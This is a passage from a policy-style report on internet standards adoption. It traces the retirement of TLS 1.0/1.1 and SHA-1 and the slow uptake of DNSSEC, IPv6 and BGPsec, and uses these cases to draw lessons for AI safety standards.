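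POODLE, an attack on SSL 3.0 that three Google researchers published in October 2014, had a very different effect. F5 Labs' *2017 TLS Telemetry Report* shows that support for SSL 3.0, the version just before TLS 1.0, dropped dramatically afterwards. When POODLE was published, browsers often retried a failed connection with an older version, so an attacker who made the first attempts fail could push both sides down to SSL 3.0 and then recover secret data with an average of 256 requests per byte.

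POODLE was harder to work around than BEAST, which explains part of the difference, and the availability of a replacement probably explains much of the rest. *TLS in the wild* (2015) scanned email and chat servers and found that only 0.03% supported nothing newer than SSL 3.0, while 39% settled on TLS 1.0 even though the scanner could use 1.2. Refusing TLS 1.0 would therefore have cut off far more of those servers than refusing SSL 3.0. Web servers may have been further ahead, but browser makers faced the same kind of problem. *Coming of Age* (Kotzias, Razaghpanah and colleagues, 2018), a study of TLS use since 2012, found that browsers adopted new algorithms quickly but were slow to drop old ones.

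### The card industry's deadline

The first firm deadline for leaving TLS 1.0 came from the payment-card industry. In April 2015 the PCI Security Standards Council, which writes the security rules for businesses that handle card data, barred those businesses from relying on SSL or TLS 1.0 to protect that data after 30 June 2016. It based this on advice from NIST that no patch could adequately repair the protocols.

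Eight months later the council moved the deadline to 30 June 2018. In *Date Change for Migrating from SSL and Early TLS*, Gray (2015) thanks associations of restaurants, retailers and hotel technology firms, among others, for their feedback. Help Net Security's *New date for migrating off vulnerable SSL and early TLS encryption* quotes the council's general manager, Stephen Orfei, as saying that the migration had proved technically simple but that "in the field a lot of business issues surfaced".

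The council attached conditions to the delay. Payment processors had to offer TLS 1.1 or better by June 2016, and new systems had to use it from the start. A merchant still using the old protocols needed a written plan describing where it used them, how it was limiting the risk in the meantime, and when it would finish replacing them. Assessors could check the plan, and the approved firms that scan merchants' systems could record an exception only if the merchant confirmed that it had a plan. Card terminals in shops could keep using the old protocols after 2018 if someone verified that the known attacks did not work on the terminals.

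So the card industry got merchants to drop TLS 1.0, and NIST helped prompt the card industry to act. The IETF played a small part at this stage. In May 2015, a month after the council's ruling, it published advice that software "SHOULD NOT" negotiate TLS 1.0 or 1.1, which in IETF documents allows exceptions. Browser makers kept both versions enabled for another five years. The card rule could not have retired both versions by itself either, because it applied only to systems that protect card data and it still allowed TLS 1.1.

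### Four browser makers agree on a date

The IETF began to formally deprecate both versions in June 2018, the month of the card deadline, according to The Record's *IETF officially deprecates TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1*. An early draft by Moriarty and her co-author had a section for standards, products and services that had dropped TLS 1.0 by the card deadline, and mentioned that the Canadian government had forbidden the old versions. The draft therefore partly recorded a change already under way, which would have helped persuade the working group that a ban was realistic.

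Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla announced in mid-October 2018 that they would remove TLS 1.0 and 1.1 from their browsers in early 2020. Each published a figure for how much traffic this would affect. Chrome's figure comes from Benjamin's *Modernizing Transport Security* (2018), Safari's from Apple's *Deprecation of Legacy TLS 1.0 and 1.1 Versions*, Edge's from Microsoft's Kyle Pflug, and Firefox's from Mozilla's *Removing Old Versions of TLS* (2018).

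| Browser | Share of connections using the old versions |
|---|---|
| Chrome | 0.5% |
| Safari | Less than 0.36% |
| Edge | Less than 1% |
| Firefox | 0.1% for TLS 1.1 alone (Mozilla later put TLS 1.0 at 0.65% to 1% that October) |

SecurityWeek reported that more than 70% of websites still accepted the old versions at the time. Few connections used them because 94% of surveyed sites also supported TLS 1.2, and browsers used it wherever they could. The remaining 6% of sites would break without the old versions, but the low share of connections suggests that most of these sites had few visitors.

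None of the four companies described an emergency. Mozilla knew of no problem with TLS 1.0 that required immediate action, and Pflug knew of no significant flaws in Microsoft's own up-to-date software. Their reasons were longer-term, and three of the companies cited the IETF's deprecation work. Benjamin described Chrome's decision as "in line with these industry standards", meaning the card rules and the IETF draft. Mozilla referred readers to the draft for the technical reasons. Pflug expected the IETF to finish the deprecation before the end of 2018 and then stop addressing new flaws in the old versions. Apple mentioned the IETF only to say that it had completed TLS 1.3.

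The debate among Chrome's developers that began with Benjamin's *Intent to Deprecate* (2018) shows that the decision was unusual, since Chrome doesn't normally announce a removal in the hope that usage will fall before the removal takes effect. Rick Byers, one of the reviewers, asked why this case should be different when "that scary 0.5% of connections" was at stake, though he was already impressed by the "coordinated industry movement". Adam Langley, a Google engineer, suggested that TLS was easier to change than most of the web. Most servers run one of a few TLS programs, so an operator usually just has to update that program, whereas an old web feature may survive in scattered pages that nobody maintains. Daniel Bratell of Opera supported the plan, but he thought a server without TLS 1.2 had probably gone five to ten years without a proper upgrade, and he saw no obvious reason why it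 would get one in the next twelve months.

By September 2019, Mozilla had negotiated an agreement with Apple, Google and Microsoft to remove TLS 1.0 and 1.1, Thomson (2019) told Mozilla's developers in *Intent to unship*. He wrote that the use of TLS 1.0 was "much higher than we would ordinarily tolerate", but that Mozilla was confident the others would keep their word. The browser makers faced a version of the dilemma that Cihon describes for AI laboratories. If only one browser blocks an old site, its users can open the site in a rival browser and may stay there. If all four block it at about the same time, the site's owner has to upgrade.

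Site owners had plenty of warning. Chrome 72 put a notice in the tools that web developers use, and Chrome 79 marked the affected sites "Not Secure" in the address bar. Thompson (2020) reports in *Intent to Remove* that the share of Chrome page loads using TLS 1.0 or 1.1 fell from 0.68% in January 2019 to 0.3% a year later. Usage was probably falling before the announcement too, so the warnings probably did not cause the whole drop. According to Petri, 97.1% of surveyed sites supported TLS 1.2 by March 2020, but Netcraft still counted more than 850,000 sites that did not. These included the California Tax Service Center and a server that the British mobile network O2 used to redirect visitors.

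Firefox 74 disabled TLS 1.0 and 1.1 on 10 March 2020. According to Mozilla's *It’s the Boot for TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* (2020), users who visited an outdated site would see an error page with a button that turned the old versions back on for every site. Mozilla reversed the change nine days later because, according to its *Firefox Release Notes* (2020), people needed access to "critical government sites" with information about COVID-19. Google and Microsoft postponed their own removals until at least July. The IETF had not set the original date, so the browser makers could change it as soon as it became inconvenient.

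Firefox disabled the old versions again on 30 June 2020, and Edge disabled them in version 84, planned for July. Chrome had also moved its full-page warning to version 84. Company administrators could override the change, in Chrome's case until May 2021. Ordinary Chrome users could click past the warning until version 98, due in February 2022, which refused the connection. Microsoft left the old versions on in Internet Explorer, its older browser, until September 2022, and let organisations switch them back on after that.

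### RFC 8996 and the servers that remain

RFC 8996 appeared in March 2021, more than two years after Pflug had expected it. It changed the IETF's earlier "SHOULD NOT" to "MUST NOT" and requires a program that receives a TLS 1.0 hello message to refuse and close the connection. Moriarty and Farrell describe a modest purpose for it, which was to give developers "additional justification" for dropping the old versions and to help product teams phase them out.

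RFC 8996 also updated more than 80 other IETF documents at once, which no browser maker could have done. These documents, which included standards for email and internet telephony, cited TLS 1.0 or 1.1, and some still set an old version as the minimum. According to the Internet Society, the US National Security Agency and the Dutch cyber security centre also advised against the old versions at around the same time.

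Public servers changed much less than browsers did. When RFC 8996 came out, SANS, a security training organisation, found that the share of web servers supporting the old versions had not fallen significantly in the previous six months, although browsers had been blocking those versions for most of that time. The Record reported that Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, listed more than 32 million servers and devices that still accepted them. *Changes in SSL and TLS support in 2024* (Kopriva, 2024) reports that around 22% of public web servers accepted them throughout that year. The scans behind that figure covered 124 to 166 million internet addresses, which implies roughly 27 to 37 million servers. The two counts may not cover the same machines, but they give no sign of a large decline.

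More recent figures are similar for servers that merely accept the old versions. *Operationalising Post Quantum TLS* (2026) examined 5,982 server configurations and found that 21.8% still permitted TLS 1.0 or 1.1. Support may be more common among public services. *A worldwide overview on the information security posture of online public services* (2023) found that 33.1% of the platforms surveyed supported TLS 1.0 and 35.5% supported TLS 1.1.

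Far fewer sites use the old versions than still accept them. For *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026*, Helme (2026) crawled the most popular websites and got responses from 819,002. Only 106 of them chose TLS 1.0, and none chose 1.1. The crawler can use modern versions, so it ends up with TLS 1.0 only when a site offers nothing better. Helme therefore counts a server as modern if it prefers TLS 1.3 but would accept 1.0 from an old phone, while the other surveys count it as outdated.

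The gap exists because browser makers forced sites to add TLS 1.2 to keep their visitors, but not to remove 1.0. Leaving 1.0 on causes no visible trouble, and some operators may want to keep it for customers with old equipment. TechRadar's *Many of the world's top websites still support older, deprecated security protocols* reports that the security company F5 found the 100 busiest sites more likely to support old versions than sites with much less traffic, which might be because of such customers. *Mind the Gap* (2026) classes servers that support both old and new versions as offering obsolete protocols, because the old versions may allow downgrade attacks. But an attacker can't make a browser use a version it refuses, so most of the remaining risk falls on people with outdated software.

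Embedded devices account for another part of the remainder. Kopriva says that some of the addresses in his data only display the settings page of a device such as a home router, and The Record notes that some devices cannot receive updates. One person who replied to Thomson had to take a Windows XP computer out of storage to manage an old network switch, because newer software would no longer connect to it.

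Thomson could not say how many internal company servers depended on the old versions, because Mozilla could learn little about private networks from its usage data. He also expected the old code to stay in Mozilla's encryption library for years. Red Hat, which supports its business operating systems for very long periods, was reluctant to have anything removed.

Browser makers have little influence over email servers, and Kopriva found that about 30% of those servers still accepted the old versions in 2024. His figure for web servers was lower. That gap is consistent with browsers having caused much of the retirement on the web, though the two groups of servers also differ in other ways.

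SSL 3.0 suggests that some servers may support TLS 1.0 and 1.1 for many more years. Eleven years after the POODLE attack, Kopriva (2025), in *Positive trends related to public IP ranges from the year 2025*, still found just over a million web servers that supported SSL 3.0, down from almost two million at the start of that year.

### Did the standard lead or follow?

If "the standard" means RFC 8996, it can't have caused browsers to block the old versions some eight months before it was published, or the card council to set a deadline in 2015. In March 2020, Netcraft called browsers the gatekeepers of the web and argued that they, unlike security standards bodies, were "in a position of power to enact change". The response to the IETF's 2015 advice supports this, since browser makers left the old versions enabled until they had agreed on a date among themselves.

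The continued use of TLS 1.0 and 1.1 on old servers after March 2021 is weaker evidence against RFC 8996's influence. The servers' owners had already ignored the browser makers, so they were unlikely to respond to an RFC. Moriarty and Farrell also wrote it largely for developers, whose decisions affect running servers only when someone installs new software.

The case for the IETF's influence is much stronger if it starts with TLS 1.2, which the IETF wrote in 2008. Browser makers could threaten to break old sites in 2018 because 94% of surveyed sites already supported TLS 1.2. They didn't have that option in 2011, so they patched the old version after the BEAST attack. A widely supported replacement was therefore close to a necessary condition for the ban, but it clearly wasn't sufficient, since TLS 1.2 went almost unused for years.

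Sites eventually adopted TLS 1.2 for speed as well as security. Mozilla and Apple both point out that it is a prerequisite for HTTP/2, another IETF standard, which makes web pages load faster. A site owner with no interest in cryptography therefore had a commercial reason to upgrade. AI developers will seldom get such a direct benefit from a safety evaluation. But the TLS record suggests that a standards body should have a workable safeguard in wide use before anybody tries to ban the alternative.

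The effect of the 2018 draft is the hardest to judge. It appeared about four months before the joint announcement, and three of the four companies cited the IETF's position to explain their decision. When Google's developers asked for final approval to remove the old versions from Chrome, they listed the draft as the specification. Rivals who jointly plan to break thousands of websites may well want a technical justification that none of them owns. But the card deadline passed in the same summer, the IETF published TLS 1.3 in August, and use of the old versions was already very low. Any of these could have prompted the announcement, and the dates alone don't show which did.

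Many of the people involved also worked with both the IETF and the browser makers. Peter Saint-Andre, who defended the plan in the Chrome debate as a Mozilla employee, had co-written the IETF's 2015 advice. Alvestrand, who wrote the IETF's mission statement, joined the same debate to warn that people configure their household devices through a browser. Engineers like these may have used the IETF to build agreement for something they already wanted their employers to do. If so, it makes little sense to ask which organisation influenced the other.

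Thomson's message to Mozilla's developers is the closest thing to direct evidence of what the standard and the browser makers each contributed. He cited the IETF draft to explain what was wrong with the old versions. He was confident that Mozilla could safely drop them because the other three browser makers had committed to doing the same.

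## Why SHA-1 was replaced while DNSSEC and IPv6 lagged

TLS 1.0 and 1.1 had a ready replacement, and powerful browser makers backed their retirement, so that case alone can't show which factor mattered more. Other internet upgrades had a respectable standard but lacked one or both. SHA-1, a weak algorithm once used to sign the certificates of most secure websites, almost disappeared from public use within about three years of the first serious deadline. DNSSEC, which protects the internet's directory of names, has been available for much longer but still covers a small minority of domains. IPv6, which gives the internet more addresses, took three decades to reach about half of users. Almost nobody uses BGPsec, which protects the routes that traffic takes.

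### What a hash does in a certificate

When a browser opens a secure page, the website sends it a certificate, a file that ties the site's name to its encryption key. A company called a certificate authority vouches for the file by signing it. Mill explains in *Why Google is Hurrying the Web to Kill SHA-1* that the authority signs only a short digest of the file, which it produces with a hash function. SHA-1 is a hash function that turns a file of any length into a string of 40 characters, and changing a single character in the file gives a completely different string. The browser computes the digest itself and checks that it matches the one the authority signed.

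The check fails if someone can make two files with the same digest, called a collision. An attacker could then prepare two certificates with matching digests, one for a harmless site of his own and one for a bank. He would ask an authority to sign the harmless one and copy its signature onto the other, and a browser would accept the forgery. One of Mill's readers pointed out that an authority can add a random serial number to each certificate, which the attacker would have to guess in advance.

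A website could not protect itself just by upgrading its own certificate. If a bank bought a new certificate that used SHA-2, the stronger replacement, an attacker could still forge a SHA-1 certificate in the bank's name. A browser that saw only the forgery would have no sign that the bank had upgraded. As Mill puts it, while browsers support SHA-1 for someone, "anyone's certificate can be forged with it". The bank's new certificate would not make it any safer from forgery until browsers stopped accepting SHA-1 from everybody.

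### From the 2005 attack to the 2017 collision

Finding a SHA-1 collision by brute force takes about 2^80 attempts. In 2005 cryptographers published a method that needed 2^69, roughly 2,000 times fewer. NIST recommended moving away from SHA-1 the same year (Peteroy, 2013, *Security Advisory 2880823*). It told US federal agencies to stop using the algorithm for digital signatures after 2010, then extended the deadline to the end of 2013. In 2011 the CA/Browser Forum, a group of browser makers and certificate authorities, recommended in its first common rules that all authorities drop SHA-1 as soon as possible.

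This advice had little visible effect on the web. Mill estimated in 2014 that about 90% of encrypted websites still used SHA-1. One of his readers noticed that the site of 18F, a technology office within the US government, was among them.

In November 2013, Microsoft set the first deadline with real consequences. Certificate authorities in its root programme, the list of authorities that Windows trusts, could not issue SHA-1 certificates for websites after 1 January 2016 (Microsoft, 2013). An authority that lost its place on the list would have little left to sell. Windows would stop accepting SHA-1 certificates on 1 January 2017.

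Peteroy, who worked on security at Microsoft, pointed to the history of MD5, an older hash function, to justify the policy. Researchers found an MD5 collision in 2004, and by the end of the decade they had used the weakness to forge a certificate. Chrome dropped MD5 only in 2011. A year later, researchers uncovered Flame, spyware whose makers had forged a certificate with an unpublished MD5 technique. SHA-1 seemed to be on the same path, since by 2012 the best known attack needed only 2^61 steps.

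In September 2014 Google gave site owners a reason to act much sooner. Chromium Blog's *Gradually Sunsetting SHA-1* (2014) announced warnings that would depend on when a site's certificate expired and grow more severe over three versions of Chrome.

| SHA-1 certificate expires | Chrome 39 (November 2014) | Chrome 40 | Chrome 41 (early 2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to May 2016 | No warning | No warning | Yellow triangle |
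| June to December 2016 | No warning | Yellow triangle | Yellow triangle |
| 2017 or later | Yellow triangle | Blank page icon, as for an unencrypted site | Red cross |

Anyone who had bought a long-lasting certificate therefore faced a warning within months, years before it expired. Google's own SHA-1 certificates lasted three months, so Chrome's warnings never affected them. Mill thought this was good practice, because a company that replaces its certificates every three months soon learns to do it easily, but some of Mill's readers called it hypocrisy.

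Certificate authorities objected to the timetable. They cited an estimate that a collision would cost $2 million in 2012, $700,000 in 2015 and $173,000 in 2018, and argued that no practical attack was likely before 2018. Mill found this absurd because a government would pay $2 million, and the makers of Flame had already shown they were willing to forge certificates. Google also risked losing users to rival browsers, since neither Microsoft nor Mozilla had announced warnings like Google's.

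The CA/Browser Forum later wrote Microsoft's date into its own rules, banning new SHA-1 certificates across the industry from January 2016. By that November, only 2.5% of the certificates found online still used SHA-1, according to the certificate vendor AffirmTrust. This figure and Mill's 90% come from different counts, but that difference alone can't explain such a large fall.

Some payment firms could not meet the deadline. In 2016 Worldpay, First Data and others asked for new SHA-1 certificates because many of their card terminals could not read anything newer. They had to justify the request to the browser makers, who allowed a limited number of short-lived certificates.

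In February 2017 researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published the first public SHA-1 collision, two different PDF files with the same digest. Google had already removed SHA-1 from its browser, as planned in VentureBeat's report *Google will drop SHA-1 encryption from Chrome by January 1, 2017*. Edge and Internet Explorer began blocking SHA-1 sites on 9 May, though Microsoft (2017) exempted certificates that companies issue for internal use. SHA-1 lasted longer in less visible places. *Microsoft to use SHA-2 exclusively starting May 9, 2021* (Degracia, 2021) announced that Microsoft's own major services would stop using it, sixteen years after the first attack.

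Most websites moved off SHA-1 before anyone had publicly broken it, which is unusual. The experience with MD5 had clearly frightened the browser makers, but that warning dated from 2008, and the certificate industry still sold SHA-1 certificates for years afterwards. The change between 2013 and 2016 was that companies with control over browsers and operating systems set deadlines and attached penalties to them. The upgrade they were enforcing was also easy, because certificates expire anyway and by 2014 nearly all current software could read SHA-2.

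### Three upgrades that dragged

DNSSEC protects the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that computers use to turn a name such as example.com into a numerical address. The original system cannot prove that an answer is genuine, so an attacker on a café's network can send visitors to the wrong server. Under DNSSEC, the operator of each part of the directory signs its records. The root's operator vouches for the key of .com, the operator of .com vouches for the key of example.com, and the operator of example.com signs its address. A computer that knows the root's key can check the whole chain.

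The IETF published a first version of DNSSEC in the 1990s and the basis of the current one in March 2005. In 2025, 36% of users' lookups went through a service that checks DNSSEC signatures, but only 7% of domains had a complete chain of signatures to check, according to *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) from APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. The industry news site CircleID argues that the 7% figure is the better measure of adoption because it reflects domain owners' choices, whereas for most people, signature checking depends on the service their internet provider uses.

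DNSSEC protects a lookup only if the domain is signed and someone checks the signatures. TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026), which uses Cloudflare data, found that 9.9% of lookups between July and September were for signed domains, but only 0.57% were protected end to end.

IPv6 was designed to solve a shortage of addresses. IPv4, the older version of the Internet Protocol, has room for about 4.3 billion, which is fewer than one per person. The IETF published IPv6, with a practically unlimited supply, in 1995 and revised it in 1998. A device that has only an IPv6 address cannot communicate directly with one that has only an IPv4 address, so the first transition plan was for networks to run both until everybody had IPv6, when they could switch IPv4 off.

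Networks are still running both IPv4 and IPv6. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) reports that the share of Google's users reaching it over IPv6 rose to half for the first time in April, while APNIC's own measurement, which weights each country by its number of internet users, was 42%. In *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, the network engineer Randy Bush (2026) objected that IPv6 made up only about 10% of the traffic at a large exchange in Seattle, where networks hand data to one another. That figure probably understates everyday use, because a popular video may cross the exchange only once, on its way to a provider that then delivers it to thousands of customers.

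BGPsec is a security extension to the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which internet networks use to announce to each other which addresses they can reach. Each network passes an announcement on to its neighbours, and the network receiving it largely accepts it without verification, so a false announcement can pull traffic towards the wrong network. With BGPsec, every network along the path signs the announcement before passing it on, so the recipient can verify each step.

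The IETF standardised BGPsec in 2017. APNIC's *BGPsec* (2025) described the result as "no deployment", and *ASPA RPKI cryptographic upgrade for BGP path security*, from the routing software company Noction, puts current use near zero. Network operators have adopted a simpler measure much more widely, the route origin authorisation, which is a signed record of which network may announce a given block of addresses. It can't show whether the rest of the path is genuine, but according to Noction it covers more than half of the world's routes.

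### Who pays and who benefits

In each case, much of the benefit goes to people who do not pay for the upgrade.

| Upgrade | Who pays | Who benefits | What a lone adopter gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-2 certificates | Site owners and certificate authorities | Visitors to every secure site | Almost nothing until browsers reject SHA-1 |
| DNSSEC | Domain owners, registries such as the operator of .com, and services that check signatures | Domain owners and their visitors | Little, unless visitors use a service that checks |
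| IPv6 | Internet providers and websites | Mainly networks that need more addresses | Room to grow, though it must keep IPv4 as well |
| BGPsec | Network operators | Everyone whose traffic uses the protected path | Almost nothing until its neighbours join |

DNSSEC requires work or spending from so many parties that each can reasonably wait for another. *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) describes the burden on each. A registry might need two or three times as much bandwidth. The .com registry would probably also have needed more server memory, although the IETF was working on a change to reduce this. Registrars, which sell domain names, compete on price and would add DNSSEC only if customers asked for it. Domain owners would have to create and manage cryptographic keys. Ordinary users would be safer, but most don't know the problem exists,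 so they don't ask for DNSSEC.

Automation has since reduced the work for domain owners. Registries for several countries, including Switzerland, Sweden and the Czech Republic, now pick up a domain's new keys without anyone submitting them by hand. The .com registry, which holds 42% of all domains, can't do the same without approval from ICANN, the body that oversees the domain name system.

The incentive to adopt IPv6 depends on a network's age. An established internet provider has paid for equipment and addresses that work with IPv4, and APNIC thinks it is perfectly rational to keep using them for as long as possible. A new provider has few IPv4 addresses and may save money by building on IPv6 from the start, as Reliance Jio did with its mobile network in India. IPv4 addresses have also become more expensive to use. Tom's Hardware's *IPv6 usage reaches historic 50 percent across Google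 services, matching IPv4* notes that since 2024 Amazon has charged its cloud customers half a cent an hour for each IPv4 address. That comes to about $44 a year, which is trivial for one server but adds up for a company with thousands.

SHA-1 was replaced sooner because some companies could force the change without breaking much, even though a lone adopter gained little from switching. A few browser makers, and Microsoft through its root programme, could impose rules on the fifty or so certificate authorities that browsers trusted. A ban caused tolerable disruption because almost every current browser could read SHA-2 before most sites had started to use it. Browser makers can't force DNSSEC this way, because a browser that refused unsigned domains would block more than nine-tenths of all domains. Certificate authorities must now respect DNSSEC signatures where a domain has them, but they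 can't require signatures without turning away most of their customers. BGPsec has no obvious enforcer, because no single company controls most networks' access to the rest of the internet.

### The problem of going first

Ozment and Schechter describe these difficulties with a simple model. Adopting a technology has a cost *c* for each user and a benefit *B(x)* that depends on *x*, the share of users who have already adopted it. Users adopt once *B(x)* exceeds *c*. If the benefit is below the cost when *x* is small, nobody adopts, even if everyone would gain from adopting together. Ozment and Schechter call this a bootstrapping problem, and the share at which the benefit begins to exceed the cost is the tipping point.

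Suppose, using invented numbers, that upgrading costs a network 10 units and brings a private benefit of 2, plus 12*x*, where *x* is the share of other networks that have upgraded. The net gain from upgrading is 12*x* − 8, which is positive only when more than two-thirds of the others have upgraded. If a gatekeeper imposes a penalty of 9 on every network that doesn't upgrade, the net gain becomes 12*x* + 1, which is positive even when no other network has upgraded.

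| Share of others that have upgraded | Gain from upgrading | Gain from refusing, without a penalty | Gain from refusing, with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −8 | 0 | −9 |
| One-third | −4 | 0 | −9 |
| Two-thirds | 0 | 0 | −9 |
| All | +4 | 0 | −9 |

Without the penalty, the first network to upgrade would lose 8 units, so none does. The penalty makes a network that refuses lose 9 units, so even the first one upgrades. The others follow, and all end up 4 units better off than before. Once more than two-thirds have upgraded, the gatekeeper can drop the penalty and no network has a reason to go back.

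The gatekeeper can also use a smaller penalty if it waits. Once half of the others have upgraded, any penalty above 2 is enough. A smaller penalty helps because penalties hurt the gatekeeper too. Google, for example, worried about losing Chrome users.

But a penalty works just as well for a bad standard. If the shared benefit were 6 instead of 12, each network would lose 2 units even if all of them upgraded, and a penalty of 9 would still push them all to do so. Ozment and Schechter cite earlier economic work which found that firms can similarly adopt a technology together even though they would be better off without it. A gatekeeper therefore needs to judge the standard's value correctly as well as have the power to enforce it.

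AI safety testing differs from this example because, in the Prisoner's Dilemma that Cihon describes, a developer does better by skipping a costly test no matter how many of its rivals run one. There is no tipping point, so a gatekeeper could never safely drop the penalty. Other practices, such as a common format for evidence, might behave more like an internet standard and become more useful to customers as more developers adopt them.

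Security standards meant to prove who sent a message are also hard to adopt gradually. When only some networks sign their announcements, a network that receives an unsigned one can't tell whether it is a forgery or comes from an honest neighbour that hasn't upgraded. If it accepts unsigned announcements, the signatures achieve little, but if it rejects them, it cuts itself off from everyone who hasn't upgraded. DNSSEC avoids this problem because .com can publish a signed record showing whether example.com has signatures. BGPsec has no equally simple solution. *ARIN CHI-NOG 13 State of Routing Security*, a post on the network engineer's blog Router Jockey, points out that one network without BGPsec breaks the chain for the whole path.

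### Ways past the tipping point

Ozment and Schechter consider a penalty on everyone, but they also suggest requiring some users to adopt the technology, paying part of the cost, bundling it with something people want, and getting a group to adopt it together. These gentler methods have had mixed results.

Visa and Mastercard required only online merchants to use HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic. Merchants and banks complied, but hardly anyone else adopted it. By 2006 the web had fewer than 300,000 certificates, while .com alone had 40 million names. HTTPS became nearly universal only after free certificates removed most of the cost and browsers began marking unencrypted pages as insecure.

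Governments had little success with incentives for IPv6. South Korea and Japan offered tax breaks, and Belgium and Singapore told private companies to support it. *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (RFC 8170; Thaler, 2017) judges that few of these measures were valuable enough to drive significant deployment. It gives more credit to two events arranged by the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation. On World IPv6 Day in 2011, competing websites switched IPv6 on together for a day, so none of them risked losing customers to the others if something broke. Some found no problems and left it on. At World IPv6 Launch a year later, they agreed to keep it on permanently. Browser makers relied on the same protection against losing customers to competitors when they made a joint announcement about old TLS versions in 2018.

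Software makers can sometimes remove the burden of adoption entirely by changing a default. Thaler's example is Explicit Congestion Notification, a way for routers to signal that a connection is overloaded before they start losing data. The IETF standardised it in 2001, but early use crashed some home routers, and deployment stalled. Then Linux and Windows servers began to accept the feature whenever another computer requested it, which carried almost no risk. Support among the top million websites rose from near zero in 2008 to 65% in late 2014, and most of their operators probably never made a decision about it. Far fewer connections used the feature, because it had to be active at both ends and on the routers between them.

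Some technologies can spread without first reaching a tipping point. SSH, a secure way to control a distant computer, replaced an older tool called telnet without any mandate. Rosasco and Larochelle, in *Lessons from the Success of SSH*, attribute this to its ease of use and to the benefit a company could get from SSH whether or not anyone else had it. Administrators were mostly connecting to their own machines and already feared password theft. A frontier developer has a similar reason to protect its model weights from theft, since it would suffer much of the loss itself.

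In *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (RFC 5218), Thaler and Aboba (2008) reached much the same view from eight case studies. They found that a protocol's early success depended mainly on whether it met a real need and whether people could adopt it one at a time. Ideally, those who bore the burden of adopting it would also benefit. Good technical design mattered surprisingly little. WEP, the first encryption system for Wi-Fi, had serious flaws but spread widely because each household or office could turn it on alone and had no alternative. Thaler and Aboba wrote for the Internet Architecture Board, which advises the IETF, yet they thought many successful protocols would have failed the IETF's own review.

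The bootstrapping model predicted DNSSEC's adoption poorly. Ozment and Schechter expected that subsidies, government requirements and bundling would together be enough to get DNSSEC widely adopted "by those who would benefit from it", though they would not say how quickly. Twenty years later, 7% of domains have it. They may have underestimated how large the push needed to be, and may also have overestimated how many people would benefit.

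### Were the slow standards harder, or less needed?

DNSSEC, IPv6 and BGPsec may have lagged because they gave adopters less benefit for the effort than replacing SHA-1 did. If so, the lack of a gatekeeper explains much less of the lag.

An obvious objection to DNSSEC is that HTTPS already does much of the same job. An attacker who sends a bank's customer to the wrong server still needs a valid certificate for the bank's name, and without one the browser will warn the customer. The security company Qrator, in *Designed to protect, difficult to deploy* (2026), puts HTTPS at more than 95% of web traffic, so most web users already have that protection. DNSSEC would still help with email, and with attacks that trick an authority into issuing a real certificate, but it is harder to persuade people to adopt it for those benefits. Some internet providers have turned signature checking off after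 using it. APNIC (2025) reports that others are turning it on, and that some providers find the case for it unclear.

IPv6 competed with network address translation (NAT), which lets a household or company share one IPv4 address. NAT causes problems for some applications, but Thaler and Aboba note that anyone could install it without coordinating with others, and it relieved the address shortage immediately. Some early supporters of IPv6 also lost credibility by exaggerating its security and predicting that IPv4 addresses would run out years earlier than they did.

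*Study of Post Quantum status of Widely Used Protocols* (2026) attributes BGPsec's limited use to its complexity. An expert quoted by SIDN, the registry for Dutch domains, in *Adoption of RPKI/ROV security protocol progressing very quickly* says that BGPsec's need for processing power will delay widespread use. According to Router Jockey, the router maker Cisco never built BGPsec into its main products, so many operators could not have used it.

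These explanations fit much of the evidence, but they don't account for differences between countries that use the same technology. The Internet Society reports that 73% of users in France reach Google over IPv6, against 10% in neighbouring Spain. IPv6 is no harder to install in Spain, and both countries had many older networks. The decisions of a few large internet providers probably explain more of that gap. India's 72% is better evidence that need matters, because its newer networks had fewer IPv4 addresses to fall back on.

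Earlier secure versions of BGP also failed to spread. *Modeling Adoptability of Secure BGP Protocols* (Chan, Dash and colleagues, 2006) noted that several existed and hardly anyone had adopted them, more than a decade before the IETF standardised BGPsec. Because several designs failed, a shared problem, such as the need for many independent networks to adopt a protocol together, seems a more likely explanation than one design being too complicated. *Is Crunching Public Data the Right Approach to Detect BGP Hijacks?* (2025) attributes the lack of adoption to the scale and inertia of the existing internet, which persisted despite efforts to create incentives.

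SHA-1 gives the clearest evidence that adoption depends on more than difficulty and need. The algorithm was weak in 2005 and became weaker, and a stronger replacement already existed. Yet around 90% of sites kept using it until browser makers threatened to mark them as unsafe. If need had been enough, sites would have moved steadily as the attacks improved. The threat wasn't the only change, since upgrading became easier as old computers that couldn't read SHA-2 went out of use. But the technology didn't suddenly become easier in 2014, when the threat came.

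IPv6 also counts against the simplest version of the tipping-point theory. In the invented example, adoption accelerates by itself once it passes two-thirds. IPv6 use has grown by about ten percentage points every three years since 2018, and it stayed just below half for most of the year before April 2026. One reason may be that a network saves little by adopting IPv6 while it must also keep IPv4 for everyone who hasn't. Thaler makes this point by distinguishing between adopting two technologies and moving from one to the other. The tipping point for switching IPv4 off could be much closer to 100% than to two-thirds.

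Routing security engineers seem to have accepted that they can't get everyone to upgrade at once. According to Router Jockey, the IETF's working group moved away from signing every step of a route and towards checks that networks can adopt separately. Its newer standard, ASPA, lets a network publish a signed list of the providers it buys connections from, so others can spot a path that makes no commercial sense. ASPA verifies less than BGPsec would, but it is useful even when only some networks publish lists. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) found that about 0.5% of networks had published one within roughly a year of the European registry making this easy.

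## Can consensus keep pace with the technology?

Most of the delay for DNSSEC and IPv6 came after publication, while networks decided whether to adopt them. An AI safety standard could fail earlier, because the models it describes may be out of date before the committee finishes writing it. Cryptographers have usually taken four to eight years to produce a major standard. They spent much of that time finding out whether an algorithm was safe, which no procedure could have sped up much, and some of it on choices that a committee might have made faster.

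### How long the cryptographic standards took

| Standard | Work began | Published | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 1997 | 2001 | Newly certified Wi-Fi equipment had to support it from 2006 |
| TLS 1.3 | 2014 | August 2018 | About 94% of web traffic on Cloudflare's network by the third quarter of 2026 |
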